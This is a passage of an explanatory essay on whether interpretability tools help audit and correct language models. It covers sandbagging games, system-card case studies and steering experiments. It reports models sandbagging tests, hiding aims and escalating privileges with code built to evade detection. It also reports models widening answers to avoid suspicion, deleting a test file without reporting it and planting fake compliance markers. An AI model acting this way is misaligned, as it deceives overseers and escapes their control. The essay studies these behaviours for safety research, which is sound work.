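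Internal measurements might not help with the hardest targets. On the 14 models trained on example conversations and given the stronger training against confessing, no tool of either kind added more than 2.1 points. If a dangerous model hides its aims as well as these do, AuditBench gives little reason to expect internal measurements to expose it when its behaviour does not.

### Models that hide what they can do

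Internal measurements did better in a game about sandbagging, which means concealing an ability during a test. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a red team at the UK AI Security Institute prepared five models, two of which scored below their ability on some tests. A blue team had to identify those two. In the first phase it had 160 person-hours and could read transcripts, try different prompts and use deception probes. In the second it had another 80 hours and could also train the models.

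In the first phase, the blue team relied mainly on transcripts and prompts. It classified one of the five models correctly, while random guessing would have averaged two or three. The team caught one of the sandbagging models after a different prompt raised its score by eight points. It also accused all three harmless models, each with more than 90% confidence, and declared the other sandbagging model the only one fit to deploy.

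The probes did better than the transcripts. They correctly indicated deception in one of the sandbagging models across many tasks, and Taylor and colleagues judge that they would have led to somewhat better predictions. But they also raised false alarms. Without labels, the blue team couldn't validate the scores and hardly used them.

Training was the most effective way to detect sandbagging. After training on a single correct example of a test question, both sandbagging models showed their full ability on that test, although for one the researchers found this out only after the game. Some harmless models improved too, so improvement didn't prove sandbagging. In the second phase, the team correctly concluded that the model it had wanted to deploy was sandbagging and that one other model was harmless. It also dropped its correct suspicion of the other sandbagging model, and judged two of the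 five models correctly overall. Training changes the weights, but its evidence is a test score, so it is a behavioural method that requires access to the model.

The game had only one blue team and a few models, so it can't establish a detection rate for any method. It may also have understated how well reading transcripts can detect sandbagging. The red team trained the models directly to underperform, so their written reasoning contained no decision to do so. A model that reached that decision through its own reasoning might write its plan in the transcript.

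### Signs of concealment in deployed models

Problems in commercial models arise without anyone planting them, so investigators can't check their findings against a known answer. The main public evidence comes from system cards, in which developers report how they tested a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 lists three methods the company used to investigate particular behaviours: activation oracles, SAE features and attribution graphs, which trace how features affect one another and the output. The behaviours included switching languages unexpectedly and falsely reporting what a tool had returned.

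Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later used their natural-language autoencoders to explain behaviours of this kind, as well as the rhyming couplets. For example, their explanation for replies in Russian was faulty training data that paired English prompts with answers left in another language. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) described four of the behaviours to two older Claude models, without providing any activations, and asked for the five most likely causes. For every behaviour, both models included the published explanation in their first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. An investigator therefore wouldn't have needed the autoencoder to think of these explanations, though it may have helped to confirm which guess was right.

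Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model released only to selected partners in April 2026, describes how the company monitored SAE features during training. Anthropic chose features for concepts such as deception, unsafe behaviour and distress, recorded how strongly each became active, and flagged a transcript if a feature's peak activation was in the top 1% of a reference set. With many features, such a rule flags a lot of harmless text by chance, so Anthropic used Claude to group the flagged transcripts and discard uninteresting ones, such as those where the model was only reading about deception. People then reviewed the worst of the remaining transcripts.

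In one flagged transcript, the model searched the file system for information about how its task would be scored while a feature labelled "strategic manipulation" was active. In another, the model had no tool for deleting files, so it emptied them instead, and a feature for guilt and shame was active as it planned this. A reader could have spotted both actions in the transcripts. The features' advantage may be that they picked these transcripts out of a very large number, but Anthropic doesn't report how many a language model would have found by reading the same text.

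The most striking cases involve concealment by early versions of the model. In one case, the model lacked permission to edit certain files and found a way to run code with privileges it wasn't supposed to have. It designed the code to disable itself afterwards and added a comment saying this would keep later file comparisons clean. Features for manipulation and concealment became active. Anthropic also used an activation verbalizer, a tool that describes activations in words, which described the step as a "cleanup to avoid detection". If that description is accurate, the internals contradict the innocent reason given in the comment. But the model had called its plan "sneaky" in the transcript, so a reader already had reason to doubt the comment.

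In the other case, the model had instructions not to read database records containing the answer to its task. It wrote a search that was too broad, saw the answer and submitted it with a confidence interval it had widened to avoid looking suspicious. The model wrote that the interval should be "tight but not implausibly tight", so the widening was clear without internal measurements. The measurements are more informative about the search. No worrying feature was active when the model wrote it, and Anthropic takes this to mean that the search was an accident.

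The absence of an active feature is usually poor evidence that a model is innocent, because the SAE's dictionary may not contain the relevant feature. Elsewhere in the card, the verbalizer indicated that the model was thinking about a grader while the SAE showed nothing, and Anthropic suspects that the SAE was too small. The inference about the search is somewhat stronger because features for cheating became active later in the same transcript, so the dictionary could represent at least cheating. Still, nobody could check whether the model had meant to find the answer.

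Anthropic acknowledges that verbalizers, which describe a model's activations in words, can invent details, so it looks for concepts that recur across many tokens. This is a sensible precaution, but repeated mentions aren't independent observations, because the same tool produces them from neighbouring activations on the same text.

Some of the evidence comes from interventions. Anthropic cut off transcripts just before the model did something destructive, such as deleting files the user hadn't asked it to delete, and had the model continue each one many times. Steering towards calm, positive emotions made the model deliberate less and take destructive actions more often, while steering towards frustration or caution had the opposite effect. Strengthening a feature for unsafe code could also stop the model from searching for passwords and other credentials, usually because it refused the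 task. Weakening the feature stopped the search too, but in that case the model didn't consider searching and tried ordinary methods. The transcripts alone would not have shown that strengthening and weakening the same feature could both prevent the search.

Anthropic had less success in finding out how training had increased some kinds of misbehaviour. It struggled to trace the changes to particular internal representations. Searching the training data for telling phrases and commands was simpler and more useful, and in some cases revealed the cause without examining the model's internals.

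### Tests that the model recognises but doesn't mention

A model that recognises a test may write "this looks like a test". If it doesn't, its activations may be the only direct evidence that it recognised the test. Anthropic looked for this unwritten recognition in automated audits of Mythos Preview, in which another model plays the user and sets up tempting situations. Anthropic first removed scenarios that mentioned testing or monitoring. It then applied the verbalizer at the start of each of Mythos Preview's turns and had a language model judge whether the resulting description treated the conversation as a test.

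By this measure, 7.6% of turns showed awareness of a test, mostly unspoken, 83.0% showed none, and 9.4% were ambiguous. For comparison, Anthropic examined about 2,700 turns from its staff's coding sessions. Only seven (roughly 0.3%) showed unspoken awareness, and none mentioned a test. So the verbalizer doesn't report test awareness indiscriminately. But as Anthropic points out, the audits involved higher stakes than the coding sessions, and false alarms might be more common in real conversations with equally high stakes.

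In one published example, the model is a shopping assistant on an illegal marketplace, and a user asks it to buy weapons-grade uranium. The model's visible reasoning discussed only nuclear proliferation, but the verbalizer described a "safety evaluation context". Nearly anyone reading that conversation would suspect a test, so the verbalizer could have produced the same description by reconstructing the text from the activations and drawing its own conclusion. Anthropic also built a probe for awareness of tests, which agreed only weakly with the verbalizer. Both instruments gave a strong signal in the four published examples, which makes those cases more convincing individually but doesn't make the overall rate more reliable.

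The card doesn't compare these rates with the guesses of a model that had read only the transcripts. Such a comparison would show how many of the scenarios look like tests from the transcripts alone, though it couldn't settle whether Mythos Preview had recognised them as tests.

Two cases from training concern graders instead of tests. In one, the instructions ruled out macros, which are small automation scripts. The model used them anyway and added a line setting a variable called "No_macro_used" to true, though nothing else in the code used that variable. The verbalizer's output described this as a compliance marker meant for potential checkers. In the other case, the model deleted a test file it had been told not to modify and didn't report the deletion. The verbalizer's descriptions included worry about a penalty. The model never mentioned a grader in either transcript, but a reader could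 easily guess at one from the variable's name in the first case, and the prompt in the second mentioned a reward. Anthropic says it didn't test whether thinking about a grader affected the model's actions.

### Suppressing evaluation awareness

A model's awareness that it is being tested matters to a developer mainly if the model behaves worse without it. Reading activations can't show whether it does, so Anthropic has tested this by steering, which changes the activations while the model runs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) reportedly had a measured rate of misaligned behaviour of 0% in ordinary tests and roughly 8% when Anthropic suppressed its evaluation awareness.

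A rise like this needs a control, because interfering with a network at random can also make it behave badly. According to the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic collected pairs of similar prompts, such as one in which an agent recognises a test and one in which it doesn't, and subtracted their activations to get a direction. It made two more directions the same way, for being monitored and for behaving differently when observed. During the audits, it subtracted each direction from the activations of an early version of the model, about as strongly as possible without garbling the text. As controls, it used directions computed from unrelated pairs, such as a train arriving and a train leaving.

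Suppressing the three directions made the model mention tests less often and misbehave moderately more. The clearest increase was in helping users who wanted to do harm, with smaller increases in obeying harmful system prompts and deceiving users. No transcript scored more than 4 out of 10 for deception. The control directions had smaller effects, or effects that Anthropic could not distinguish from chance. Even when steered, the model misbehaved less than Opus 4.6 did without steering.

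This is the best example in the system cards of something that behaviour doesn't reveal, because it gives an estimate of how the model would act if it didn't recognise the tests. The estimate may be biased, though, because prompts about being tested probably also differ from the prompts they're paired with in how suspicious the situation seems. If so, subtracting the direction could make the model less wary of harmful requests in general, so that it would help more users with bad intentions whether or not it had ever thought about tests. A control direction made from sentences about trains can't rule this out, and a better control would be one made from suspicious and innocent requests that don't mention tests.

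Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 also reports that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that internal analyses indicate it is aware of breaking the rules while it does so. The card describes rates of awareness of tests and graders as "significant, and not always verbalized". Awareness of graders increased during training and was lower in deployment settings. Anthropic also found the model's reasoning text denser and harder to interpret than that of earlier models, so readers may learn less from its transcripts.

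### Predicting behaviour with and without the tools

In August 2026, Karvonen and colleagues published a comparison of the tools against a transcript-only baseline, which the system cards mostly lack. They had reason to hope the tools would do well, since Karvonen had led the work on activation oracles and his three co-authors had helped develop natural-language autoencoders.

Researchers can test an explanation of a model's behaviour without knowing what the model really believes, because a good explanation should help them predict when the behaviour will change. For example, if the explanation is that two names in a program misled the model, they can change the names and check whether the model stops making the mistake.

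An automated pipeline called CHIVE produces such experiments in four steps:

1. It runs the model on thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and collects 30 responses to each.
2. An AI investigator reads the responses and picks out unexpected behaviours.
3. The investigator runs 5 to 15 experiments on each behaviour. In each one it edits the prompt, collects new responses and measures how much the rate of the behaviour changes.
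4. A separate judge scores how well the experiments support the investigator's explanation.

One behaviour was a mistake that Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, made when explaining a program. The program contained a function, "randomNum(max, min)", which picks a random whole number from 0 up to one less than its first input and then adds the second. With inputs of 10 and 2, the result lies between 2 and 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9, and got it wrong in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigator renamed the inputs "a" and "b" and changed nothing else, the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30 responses, so the original names had apparently caused the mistake.

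To test the tools, Karvonen and colleagues turned such experiments into claims that a particular edit would substantially change a particular behaviour. A claim counted as true if the edit changed the behaviour's rate by at least 50 percentage points and as false if it changed the rate by 15 points or less. They left out the cases in between. The false claims were plausible, because each came from an idea the investigator had thought worth testing.

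Another AI agent, usually Claude Opus 4.8, then read the transcript and estimated the probability that the claim was true. In the baseline condition it had only the transcript. In the other conditions it could also call one tool up to five times. With an activation oracle, the agent could ask one question per call about the activations in a chosen part of the transcript. Each call to the autoencoder returned descriptions of the activations at up to 32 tokens, and each call to the SAE returned the labels of the 15 strongest features at up to 32 tokens. The agent couldn't edit the prompt or steer the model, since that would have amounted to running the experiment it was supposed to predict.

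The table gives the AUROC for 1,294 claims about Gemma, with three different models as the predicting agent.

| What the agent could use | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Transcript and autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Transcript and SAE | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

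None of the tools improved any agent's performance, and two of them made Gemini considerably worse. The result was the same for a second target, Qwen3-8B, and for a model that reasons in writing before it answers. When Karvonen and colleagues varied the number of calls and tokens for Opus, the differences between each tool's AUROC and the transcript-only AUROC ranged from −0.012 to +0.004, all compatible with zero. They also had Claude Fable 5 work overnight on improving the instructions and settings for each tool, without success.

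### Why the readings didn't help

The tools did affect the agents' answers. Opus changed its yes-or-no answer on 8% to 16% of claims, depending on the tool, and some changes were for the better. In one case, Gemma gave a wrong explanation for a piece of code, and Opus at first attributed the error to the surrounding code. The autoencoder's descriptions didn't mention the surrounding code and repeated the same wrong explanation at every token. Opus then correctly concluded that Gemma had memorised the explanation and would give it regardless of the surrounding code.

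Other readings misled Opus. In one case, a user asked what goals people set on the streaming site Twitch, and Gemma looked up the channel of a famous streamer, "xqc", whom the user hadn't mentioned. The autoencoder's descriptions were about naming famous streamers. But "xqc" also appeared in the prompt as the default setting of an unrelated tool, and Gemma had copied it from there. Without the autoencoder, Opus had noticed this and answered correctly.

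The tools usually made Opus more likely to predict that an edit would have no effect. With the autoencoder, Opus's accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on edits that changed the behaviour and rose from 74% to 81% on edits that didn't, so the loss and the gain roughly cancelled out.

Karvonen and colleagues think the underlying problem is that the readings hardly ever connect a cause with its effect. The autoencoder's text usually mentioned both the part of the prompt that mattered and the behaviour, but both were normally visible in the transcript already. The text explicitly stated that one caused the other for only 3 of 479 true claims. Vaguer hints appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, but adding them to Opus's transcript-only predictions raised the AUROC by only 0.001.

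This may also explain why the same tools do better on planted faults than on natural ones. If somebody trains a model to keep a secret word, the word can show up in the activations even when it appears nowhere in the conversation, so an auditor can look for content unrelated to the conversation. Natural behaviours are usually caused by something in the conversation itself, so nothing in the readings stands out. The successes in auditing games may therefore depend partly on how the researchers planted the faults.

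Asking the model doesn't solve the problem either. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict how edits would change their own behaviour, and the models learned to do this about as well as Opus did from reading the transcripts. But a different model trained on the same examples predicted the first model's behaviour equally well. The models had apparently learned from the examples, and showed no sign of having better access to their own internals than another model had.

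### How far the null result reaches

In a post about the study, Karvonen and colleagues say they don't think it invalidates the findings in Anthropic's system cards, because the CHIVE task differs from real investigations in several ways. Most of its behaviours are simple, such as a coding mistake or an odd choice in a story, and a model may represent an attempt to fool a grader more distinctly than the reason for a simple mistake. The test also averages over every claim, whereas investigators can concentrate on the few readings that are unusually specific or surprising. Finally, the claims in system cards are often about what a model knew or believed, whereas the CHIVE task tests predictions about the effect of an edit.

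Internal readings of how a model viewed its own actions reveal less than they seem to. Anthropic has described a model as viewing its workaround for a permissions check as legitimate. Karvonen and colleagues point out that this is reassuring only if the model wouldn't have used the workaround had it thought otherwise, which is a causal claim. To test such claims, they recommend experiments that change the prompt or the activations. Until the tools improve, they would treat internal readings as "suggestive evidence" at most. They also suggest that system cards separate what a reader could see in the transcript from what only the tools revealed.

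The null result should probably count for more than the case studies when somebody uses a reading to explain why a model did something. It covers more than a thousand claims with measured outcomes and a proper comparison, while the case studies are a small selection without one. It also concerns an easier problem, and if a tool can't help identify a misleading name in a program, there is little reason to trust it on hidden motives. Rerunning the model, where possible, is a better option anyway, since a full CHIVE investigation cost only about two dollars in fees for the investigating model.

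The study is much weaker evidence about two other uses. It didn't test whether readings can pick out a few bad transcripts from millions, a task where a tool could be valuable without explaining anything. It also deliberately excluded steering, so its results don't bear on the experiments on evaluation awareness. Editing the prompt can't easily answer the question those experiments address, because nobody knows which edit would convince a model that a test is a real situation.

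The size of any uplift also depends on how much the transcript reveals. Opus scored 0.814 by reading text from a model that wasn't trying to hide anything. A reader's score will fall if models' written reasoning becomes harder to follow, as Anthropic found with Mythos 5, or if a model starts to leave its plans out of that reasoning. The same tools could then provide an uplift without becoming more accurate.

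## Does diagnosing a fault lead to a way of correcting it?

If an instrument finds a fault that the transcripts don't show, the developer still has to correct it. Amodei compares how this might work to medicine. A doctor diagnoses a disease with an MRI scan, prescribes a drug, then scans the patient again to check progress. Developers would likewise scan a model for tendencies such as lying or seeking power, use the usual training methods to correct what they found, and repeat the scan.

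In medicine, the step from diagnosis to treatment is often harder than the comparison suggests. Doctors have been able to test for the gene behind Huntington's disease since 1993 and still can't cure it. Conversely, surgeons began using ether in the 1840s without knowing how it makes patients unconscious.

### Scan, disease, drug and follow-up

The scan corresponds to a reading from a probe, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) or an activation-to-text tool. Radiologists learned to interpret scans partly by comparing them with tissue that pathologists had examined. Researchers have no such independent check on a model's fault unless somebody planted it, and lie detectors are hard to validate for the same reason.

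It is less obvious what corresponds to the disease. If a model flatters its users, the flattery is a symptom, and the disease might be whatever in its weights produces it. Treating the symptom may be good enough if anyone can see whether the flattery has stopped, but it isn't enough if the model can conceal the fault.

A reading of a network can supply a possible correction, because researchers can add or subtract the same direction that they use to read a property. In this respect it differs from an MRI image, which can't be given to a patient as a treatment. Anthropic did something similar with "Golden Gate Claude", a version of its model in which it amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. The model then kept bringing up the bridge in unrelated conversations. Amplifying a feature can therefore change behaviour drastically, but it is harder to correct an error without causing others.

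Using the same probe to diagnose a fault and to correct it makes it hard to check whether the correction worked. If researchers remove the direction that a probe reads, the probe's score will improve whether or not the model's behaviour has changed. In the invented example of the deceptive answer, the score fell from 0.88 to 0.27 simply because ablation removed the direction that the probe reads. Researchers therefore need to check the result with a measurement that they did not use to make the correction. Amodei makes a related point in a footnote, where he compares interpretability to a hidden test set and warns developers not to train on its readings or consult them too often while adjusting one model.

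Developers can test a correction on identical copies of a model. They can apply the correction to one copy, make a random change of the same size to another, leave a third alone, and run all three on the same prompts. The random change is a necessary comparison because almost any strong intervention corrects some errors by accident. If a model gets 50 of 100 yes-or-no answers wrong and an intervention flips ten answers at random, it will correct about five and spoil about five, so a fair test has to count both.

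### A triage model that misses emergencies

In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind on medical triage. Physicians judged that 144 of 400 short patient cases contained a hazard, such as a dangerous drug interaction or an obstetric emergency, and that the rest were harmless. The researchers gave each case to Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, and asked whether anyone needed to act. It flagged 65 of the 144 hazards, a sensitivity of 45%. A linear probe on its activations separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUROC of 98.2%.

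Basu and colleagues call this a knowledge-action gap. If the activations already contain the information, it seems that adjusting them in the right direction should make the model act on it. The researchers tried four ways of doing this.

They tried concept steering on a second model, Steerling-8B, which had flagged 51 of the 144 hazards. This model passes its computation through a layer of 33,732 labelled concepts, and users can turn each one up or down. For Qwen, the researchers trained an SAE, found 3,695 features that were significantly associated with hazards, and set the top 20 to the strength they had in cases the model had flagged correctly. They also computed a correction direction,

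v = (average activation on flagged hazards − average activation on missed hazards), rescaled to length 1

and added αv to the activation at the last token. They did this at layer 22, which they call activation patching, and at layer 23, where they call v a truthfulness separator vector. The table gives the best result for each method. The figures for Steerling cover only the 132 hazards that a physician had written for the study.

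| Method | Model | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept steering | Steerling-8B | 17 of 85 (20%) | 25 of 47 (53%) |
| Random concepts, for comparison | Steerling-8B | 26 of 85 (31%) | 29 of 47 (62%) |
| SAE features | Qwen 2.5 7B | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Activation patching, α = 5 | Qwen 2.5 7B | 16 of 79 (20%) | 5 of 65 (8%) |
| Truthfulness vector, α = 10 | Qwen 2.5 7B | 19 of 79 (24%) | 4 of 65 (6%) |

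Concept steering did no better than interfering with concepts at random. Its best setting switched the hazard concepts off, which is the opposite of what the diagnosis would suggest. Basu and colleagues found that 99.92% of concept activations were below 0.01, so the layer probably contributed very little to the model's answers.

The truthfulness vector did better, but only at high strength. At α = 1, all three methods corrected as many hazards as they lost: six for activation patching, five for the truthfulness vector, and seven for a random direction. At α = 5, the truthfulness vector had a net gain of ten cases, while a random direction corrected three and lost nine. So the truthfulness vector does carry something specific to the task. The researchers ran out of computing time before they could test a random direction at α = 10.

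The four tests are not fully independent, because activation patching and the truthfulness vector use the same formula one layer apart. The researchers also computed v from the same hazards they tested it on, which should, if anything, make the result look better. Their comparison doesn't count false alarms among the 256 harmless cases, so a model that told everyone to call an ambulance would get a perfect score, correcting all 79 missed hazards and losing no correct detections.

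### Whether the model knew

The diagnosis is less reliable than an AUROC of 98.2% suggests, so poor treatments may not be the only reason the fault was not well corrected.

One problem is that the researchers' scoring program searched for phrases such as "call your doctor" and missed equivalent ones, such as advice to contact the patient's healthcare provider. A refined version raised Qwen's measured sensitivity from 45% to 73%, which cuts missed hazards from 79 to 39. Basu and colleagues say the flaw affects steered and unsteered answers equally, but it may also have affected the steering itself, because they used the original labels to compute v. If Qwen had flagged about half of the "missed" hazards in different words, v is partly a direction for choosing certain phrases.

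The probe's task was also easier than it seems. A physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazards for the study, while 188 of the 256 harmless cases were real messages from patient encounters. A classifier that could only tell cases written for the study from real ones would reach an AUROC of about 0.83. The probe did much better than that, so it must have used other information as well, but the source of each case may have helped. It also reached 0.96 at the first layer the researchers examined, before the model had processed the text much. A probe trained on physicians' labels may pick out hazards from words such as drug names, whether or not the model combines them into a judgement.

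In that case the information about hazards was decodable from Qwen, but the model may not have used it, so it isn't surprising that steering failed to correct the model. The study can't show whether Qwen made a correct judgement that didn't affect its output or never made the judgement. The study also didn't steer along the probe's direction. The cosine similarity between v and the direction separating hazardous from harmless cases was 0.50, an angle of 60 degrees.

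The SAE result is the weakest. The researchers trained the SAE on about 63,000 activations from the same 400 cases, and an average of 1,455 of its 16,384 features were active at each token, so its descriptions were barely sparse. Setting features to new values changed none of the model's outputs, even when they chose the features at random or doubled the strength. Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated, but the intervention may have been too weak.

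Both models are also small, and the study tested only one task, triage. It still gives good evidence for the modest conclusion that an accurate probe doesn't automatically supply a working correction. Basu and colleagues suggest leaving the model as it is and using the probe as a separate alarm that sends cases to a person. That would correct the system around the model if the probe also works on real messages, but the study had only 12 real messages containing hazards.

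### The villain in the model

Researchers at OpenAI got further with emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad answer makes a model behave badly in general. After training on wrong advice about car maintenance, for example, GPT-4o responded to a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the cause by comparing the model's internals before and after such training:

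1. They ran both versions on 44 questions that tend to reveal misalignment and recorded the strengths of 2.1 million SAE features.
2. They ranked the features by how much their average strength had increased, and kept the top 1,000.
3. They steered the original model with each of these and kept the ten that made it most misaligned while leaving at least 90% of its answers coherent.
4. They read the texts on which those ten features were strongest.

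The most effective feature responded to quotations from morally dubious characters, and Wang and colleagues named it the "toxic persona". Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the models given the bad training. Several of the other features responded to sarcasm. The researchers suggest that a model learns to imitate many characters from its original training text, including villains. They suggest that training on bad advice strengthens the model's tendency to imitate villains, because imitating them makes bad advice more likely, and that the model then behaves badly on other subjects too.

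*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér et al., 2026) reports similar features in four open models. Steering with a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in aligned models and lowered the rates in misaligned models nearly to their original levels. The paper also traces the features to documents in an open training corpus, with recurring stories about villains and domination.

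This is much stronger evidence than a probe's accuracy, because the researchers changed the suspected cause in both directions and the behaviour changed accordingly. But *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) argues that such experiments need a matched random control. The triage study shows why, since its random concepts corrected more errors than its meaningful ones.

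The fault also involved more than one feature. Steering GPT-4o with the toxic persona feature made it recommend illegal acts more often without making it less accurate, while steering it with a feature for sarcasm and satire did reduce its accuracy. No single feature produced the same mixture of bad behaviours as any of the misaligned models, so a developer who suppressed only the toxic persona might leave other parts of the problem in place.

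### The repair that didn't need the feature

Wang and colleagues then corrected a misaligned model without using any of these features. They took a version of GPT-4o that had become misaligned through training on 6,000 examples of insecure code and trained it further on secure code. After 35 steps with four examples each, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned, a single ambiguous case. When they trained it on correct health advice instead, 0.5% of its answers were misaligned after the same number of steps.

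The diagnosis makes this quick recovery easier to understand. If the bad examples strengthened a villainous character that the model could already imitate, a few good examples might well be enough to weaken it again. But researchers could try this remedy without the diagnosis, because training on good examples is an obvious thing to try.

The remedy was also incomplete. Training on health advice mostly stopped the misbehaviour from spreading to other subjects, but the model still wrote insecure code more often than the one trained on secure code. On a wider set of questions, some kinds of misbehaviour hadn't returned to their original level after 180 steps.

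The feature was more useful as a warning. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad training examples, the toxic persona feature became noticeably more active with only 5% bad data, while the model still scored 0% for misalignment. Misaligned answers appeared at 25% bad data when the examples were health advice and at 75% when they were code. A developer who noticed the rise could inspect the training data and remove the bad examples before the model gave misaligned answers. The feature was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks, though that model scored 0% on the same test.

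However, the researchers knew which feature to watch because they had already seen the misalignment. When they ranked features using only the training data, the toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were in the top 100, but someone would still have had to recognise them as the worrying ones. Wang and colleagues also call their case relatively straightforward, because the behaviour was known and easy to detect, and because only a brief period of training separated the two versions of the model they compared.

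### Persona vectors

Anthropic's persona vectors, also from 2025, start from an already named trait. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), an automated procedure takes a plain-language description of the trait and collects activations from two groups of responses, one showing the trait and one not. The vector is the difference between the two groups' average activations, as with the refusal direction. Researchers can use it to monitor the trait, or subtract it while the model runs to suppress the trait. The textbook says this could correct unwanted changes in character that training introduced.

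Persona vectors are convenient because the same list of numbers can be used to detect a trait and to suppress it. They don't discover what is wrong, because a person first has to suspect a fault, such as flattery, and describe it. Subtracting the vector also leaves the model's weights unchanged, so the developer has to keep subtracting it for as long as the model is in use. If the developer then checks for flattery with the same vector, the check will show a reduction because the subtraction directly lowers what it measures.

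### Looking at the data instead

Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, tells a parable about fixing a model without understanding its internals. It is based on a 2015 incident in which a Google image app labelled photographs of Black people as gorillas. In the parable, Alice studies the classifier's neurons and weights in great detail and publishes a hypothesis supported by five kinds of evidence. When another researcher edits the model as the hypothesis suggests, the model starts to label gorillas as humans. Bob, who knows nothing about neural networks, looks at the training data and notices that it contains very few Black people. He suggests adding more and retraining the model, which mostly solves the problem without side effects.

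Casper's parable can't show how often Alice would fail, because he decided that she would. Bob also diagnoses the fault, but he finds its cause in the data. He can tell that his remedy works because anyone can look at a photograph and see whether the label is right. Similarly, Anthropic found that searching the training data explained some of Claude Mythos Preview's misbehaviour more readily than examining its internal representations did.

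A reader of the parable pointed out that Google's actual solution, at least as of 2018, was to stop the app from labelling anything as a gorilla. This removed the symptom completely without anyone having to explain the error, but it left the classifier's underlying fault in place. It also had an obvious drawback, since the app could no longer recognise gorillas.

### Removing a backdoor that nobody can find

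There is a more formal argument that a fault can be corrected without being diagnosed. A backdoor is a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave, such as the year 2024 in Anthropic's sleeper agents. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can plant backdoors in a classifier that no efficient method can detect. Some of them stay hidden even from an investigator who has a complete description of the model.

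Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, show that it is sometimes possible to remove such backdoors anyway. Their techniques draw on random self-reducibility, which means working out the answer to one question from the answers to random questions. Suppose the inputs are strings of zeros and ones, and the correct answer f(x) is 1 if an unknown set of positions in x contains an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise. Then for any string r,

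f(x) = f(x ⊕ r) ⊕ f(r)

where ⊕ compares two strings position by position and gives 1 wherever they differ. Instead of asking the model about x, which may contain a trigger, the user picks r at random and asks about x ⊕ r and r. Each of these is a completely random string, so the attacker can't arrange for either to contain the trigger. If the model is wrong on 1% of all strings, the combined answer is wrong at most 2% of the time. With five different choices of r and a majority vote, the error rate falls below 0.01%.

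The user never learns whether the model had a backdoor and doesn't need access to its weights. But the method works only because the user knows how correct answers to different questions are related. One version from Goldwasser and colleagues removes all backdoors from a model, assuming the correct labels are close to a "Fourier-heavy" function, roughly one in which a few simple patterns account for much of the result. A more efficient version protects only the inputs the user cares about. Nobody has a comparable rule for honest answers, which would have to let a user work out an honest answer to one question from replies to random others. So the theory shows that developers can sometimes remove a fault without finding it, but it doesn't yet give them a way to fix a deceptive language model.

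### Automated researchers try hundreds of treatments

Developers can also try many fixes and keep whichever works. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents do this for ten faults, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks. For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed a method, trained a small open model for about half an hour on one processor, checked the score and tried again. A monitor rejected methods that used test data or copied answers from a stronger model.

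The score is the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves on each benchmark,

closed = (score after training − score before) / (1 − score before)

so a rise from 0.5 to 0.8 closes 60% of the gap. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean over three to five benchmarks. This mean is zero if any benchmark shows no improvement, so a method can't win by doing well on only one.

For each of the ten faults, the top method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Experienced researchers had proposed ideas for seven of the faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven. As Chen and colleagues acknowledge, that comparison favours the agents, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts.

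The size of the improvement depends on the test. For deception, the agents' best method closed 82% of the gap on the benchmarks. In automated audits, where a judge scores the worst behaviour from 1 to 10, the winning method lowered the average from 7.5 to about 5.7. For prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in the text it is processing, the average fell from 8.7 to 2.1.

### Whether the best methods used internals

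Some of the agents' best methods used model internals and others didn't. Of the 1,601 methods they proposed, 24% added or removed a direction in the activations.

The winning method for sycophancy steered a frozen copy of the model away from sycophancy, then trained the model to imitate the steered copy. Steering alone is temporary, but this training stores the change in the weights, so it lasts. Chen and colleagues also ran restricted versions of the search to see what had mattered. When the agents could use only ordinary training on example answers, including ones they constructed themselves, they closed 4.5% of the gap. When they could also train the model to match an unsteered copy of itself, they closed 18.7%, and with no restrictions they closed 26.4%. Steering probably accounts for much of the final gain, since 74% of the methods in the unrestricted search used it, but other techniques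 became available at the same time and each condition had only one run.

The best method for deception trained the model on its own honest answers, without steering or reading its activations. Some training prompts came in pairs that differed only in whether they contained a true or a false statement, so that the model would learn to correct falsehoods rather than contradict everything. The agent did base one choice on other people's research into networks. It changed only the attention parts of the transformer, because earlier work had located factual recall in the MLP parts and the agent was trying to avoid changing the model's knowledge.

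For jailbreaks, the agents combined training on safe answers with edits to the refusal direction. In the most realistic experiment, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 tried to correct an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 by changing only the training data. Its winning solution was about 2,400 examples built from simple templates and public datasets. The model trained on them scored 65% for alignment in the audits, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full training.

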